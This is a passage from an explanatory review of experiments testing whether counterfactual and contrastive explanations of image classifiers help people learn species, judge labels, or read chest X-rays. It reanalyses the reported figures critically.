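Even when two wings are well matched, learners still have to work out whether the colour or the pattern matters, so Vandenhende and colleagues tried naming the attribute that differed. They broke down the classifier's weights into the weights of simpler classifiers for attributes such as "striped wing", and picked the attribute whose importance rose most with the swap. In 74.5% of cases, the attribute belonged to one species and not the other, according to labels supplied with the photographs. The names would have taught learners a false difference about a quarter of the time, but they weren't tested on learners.

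A learner could also pass these tests with the wrong knowledge. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so if one species usually appears over water, someone who has learned to look for water will do well. Learners probably rarely picked up background cues like this from the swapped regions, because Goyal and colleagues found that 97% of these regions lay on the bird. Irrelevant cues would be a bigger problem in medical images, where learners can't easily recognise them as irrelevant.

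### Teaching with altered images

An altered image matches the original more closely than a second photograph can, because the pose and lighting stay the same. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted peer review, summarises an experiment with DIFFusion, a method that gradually changes a real picture from one class to another. The experiment used images of butterflies and black holes, with three groups of ten people for each. People who trained on the gradual changes did substantially better in the test than those who trained on unpaired pictures, and also better than those who saw changes made by the best competing method.

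The comparison with unpaired pictures can't separate the benefit of the method from the benefit of having pairs. The comparison with the competing method separates them better, because both groups saw one animal or black hole turn into another.

According to the summary in *PRAIB*, DIFFusion averages the internal representations of many images in each class, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the difference to the picture. It doesn't use a classifier's weights or gradients to determine this change, though the researchers used a classifier to check that the result had changed class. So the images show how two kinds of butterfly tend to differ, and may include differences that a given classifier ignores, like the chin in the altered picture of the cello. Including such differences doesn't harm a learner if the classes really do differ in that way.

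### Accepting or rejecting a label

People deciding whether to accept a classifier's label can err by accepting a wrong label or rejecting a right one. An explanation that makes every label look convincing keeps them from rejecting right labels but also leads them to accept more wrong ones.

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, studied a common explanation that shows a photograph next to the most similar training pictures of the predicted class. These pictures nearly always look convincing. A double bass mislabelled "cello" resembles the five cellos shown beside it, and the user sees no double basses, which it resembles even more. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, people who saw such pictures of birds accepted 81.5% of the wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues also showed five pictures, but took one from each of the five species the classifier rated most probable.

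The explanation gives a contrast only through examples, without marking regions or naming features. It also depends on the right class being among the five shown, which is usually the case for birds. The underlying classifier ranked the right species first for 85.9% of the test photographs and in its top five for 97.5%, so the five pictures would have included the right species for about 82% of its mistakes.

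Sixty volunteers without special knowledge of birds each judged 30 labels, about half of them wrong. The paper's main text lists 33 people in the group with pictures of one species and 27 in the other, but its appendix lists 35 and 25. The number of answers fits 33 and 27.

| | Five pictures of the predicted species | One picture from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
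| Right labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| All decisions correct | 54.6% | 64.6% |

People caught more than twice as many mistakes with the new pictures, but they also rejected more correct labels. The overall gain of ten points is slightly too high, because 53% of the labels shown to the first group were wrong, compared with 50% for the second. If half the labels shown to each group had been wrong, the gain would have been about eight points.

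A bigger problem is that the classifier is wrong much less than half the time. Nguyen and colleagues had improved it with a second network that compares the photograph with the example pictures, and this version labelled 88.6% of the test photographs correctly. The next table applies the rates from the experiment to 1,000 ordinary labels, of which 114 would be wrong.

| | Five pictures of the predicted species | One picture from each of five species |
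|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | 25 | 56 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 89 | 58 |
| Right labels rejected | 80 | 179 |
| Right labels accepted | 806 | 707 |
| Correct decisions | 831 | 763 |

The order is now reversed, and someone who accepted every label would be right 886 times. At these rates, the new pictures lead to more correct decisions only if the classifier is wrong more than about 29% of the time. These figures are only a projection, because people might reject fewer labels if they rarely saw a mistake.

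The total also gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake. With the new pictures, people caught 31 more wrong labels but raised 99 more false alarms, or about three for each extra mistake caught. That is worthwhile if a false alarm only means asking an expert to take another look and a missed mistake can do real harm. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that doubt can do damage when people must decide quickly and the stakes are high.

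In both groups, people rejected wrong labels about two and a half times as often as right ones, so the new pictures made them reject more labels without making them less selective. They still accepted about half of the wrong labels, although a picture of the right species was probably on the screen in most of those cases. The example screens also gave the classifier's confidence in its label, such as 10% or 100%. The experiment had no group that saw only the photograph, the label and the confidence, so it can't show whether either set of pictures was better than none.

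### Radiologists and false findings

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, tested altered images on a medical decision. Their classifier reports whether a chest X-ray shows a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart, so the alternative class is always the absence of that finding. Their method compresses the X-ray into a latent code with an autoencoder and moves the code along the gradient of the classifier's output:

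new code = code + λ × (gradient of the output with respect to the code)

Rebuilding the image for a series of negative values of λ gives a short video in which the evidence for the finding fades. Cohen and colleagues typically stop when the output has fallen by 30%. An output that started at 0.9 would still be above the threshold of 0.5, so the last image isn't always a counterfactual in the strict sense. The autoencoder also loses some of the evidence before the video begins, so radiologists can't see that part fade. When the finding was actually present, rebuilding an X-ray without changing the code lowered the output by 0.12 on average.

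Two radiologists, one of them apparently a co-author, looked at 240 X-rays in which the classifier had reported one of six findings. Half of the reports were false. They saw each X-ray once with three pointwise heatmaps and once with the video and a heatmap made from it. Each time, they rated their confidence in the classifier's prediction from 1 to 5. A useful explanation should raise confidence in true findings and lower it in false ones.

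The table shows how confidence changed with the video, compared with the pointwise heatmaps. The figures for single findings come from *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same experiment. Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung.

| Finding | Change for true findings | Change for false findings |
|---|---|---|
| All six | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
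| Atelectasis | +0.23 | −0.03 |

Across all six findings, only the rise in ratings for true findings was statistically significant (p = .01, against .57 for false ones). This doesn't show that the video helped the radiologists tell true findings from false ones, because that depends on the difference between the two changes. The difference is 0.11 points, with a rough 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.29 based on 240 ratings of each kind and the published spreads, so there may have been no improvement. Cohen and colleagues had expected lower ratings for the false findings and say the result raises concerns about overconfidence, though they add that some of the X-rays may have been wrongly labelled as free of the finding.

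The results for masses look better, and there is a plausible reason. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device that doctors implant under the skin, for a mass, and the video made the mistake obvious by showing the port shrink. But each figure for a single finding is based on 40 ratings, and masses and atelectasis were the best of six findings, so their results may partly be due to chance. A new experiment on masses alone could show whether the advantage is real.

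The radiologists' comments suggest a benefit that the confidence ratings may miss. Both suspected a flaw in how the classifier detects a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). One was sure that it sometimes reported a pneumothorax just because the X-ray showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a report can be true but useless, because a patient with a tube has already been diagnosed. A radiologist who discovers this learns when to ignore the classifier, but has no reason to give a true report a low rating.

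### Contrasting the AI's choice with a person's

A decision aid can improve people's decisions while they use it without making them better at deciding alone. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which recommendations with explanations did not improve people's own skill, even when the explanations contained facts they could have learned from. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that this was partly because an ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of the AI's choice, including what the user already knows.

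Their own explanations, for a task of recommending exercise, contrast the AI's choice with the answer that a separate model predicts for the average person. The system finds the dimensions on which the two choices differ, and a language model turns these into a text and adds some common-sense knowledge. The 628 participants took part online in one of five conditions:

| Condition | What participants received |
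|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| One-sided | Reasons for the AI's choice |
| Predicted alternative | Contrast with the answer a person would probably give |
| Random alternative | Contrast with a randomly chosen answer |
| Participant's own alternative | Contrast with the answer the participant had just given |

People who saw a contrast with a predicted answer improved their unaided decisions significantly more than people who saw one-sided explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. They also improved more than people who saw a contrast with a random answer, but that difference was only marginally significant. The evidence that contrasts help people learn is therefore stronger than the evidence that the choice of contrast matters. Contrasts also leave out whatever the two answers have in common, so some of the benefit may come from having less to read. The experiment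 tested only short-term learning.

Some of this should carry over to images. The alternative class would be the label that people tend to give by mistake, and the explanation method could stay the same. For a photograph of a raven, a system for beginners might always contrast "raven" with "crow", even if the classifier gave its second-highest score to another class. Goyal and colleagues came close to this when they contrasted the correct species with the one the learner had just chosen, but learners had only two species to choose from, so there was only one possible alternative.

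The text is harder to transfer. Two exercises differ on dimensions that already have names, so the explanation can state those dimensions and why they matter. A heatmap doesn't name what it highlights, and a language model that adds common knowledge about birds may give reasons that the classifier never used. Those reasons might still help people get better at identifying birds, but they would mislead them about how the classifier works.

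People's preferences are a poor guide to which version teaches most. Buçinca and colleagues mention a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians said they would prefer contrastive explanations, such as a comparison between the AI's suggestion and the usual standard of care. The study's finding doesn't show how well the clinicians would decide with such explanations. In the exercise experiment, participants who had to answer first and then saw a contrast with their own answer didn't differ significantly in learning or accuracy from those who saw a contrast with a predicted answer. But those who had to answer first felt less competent, less autonomous and less connected to the AI.
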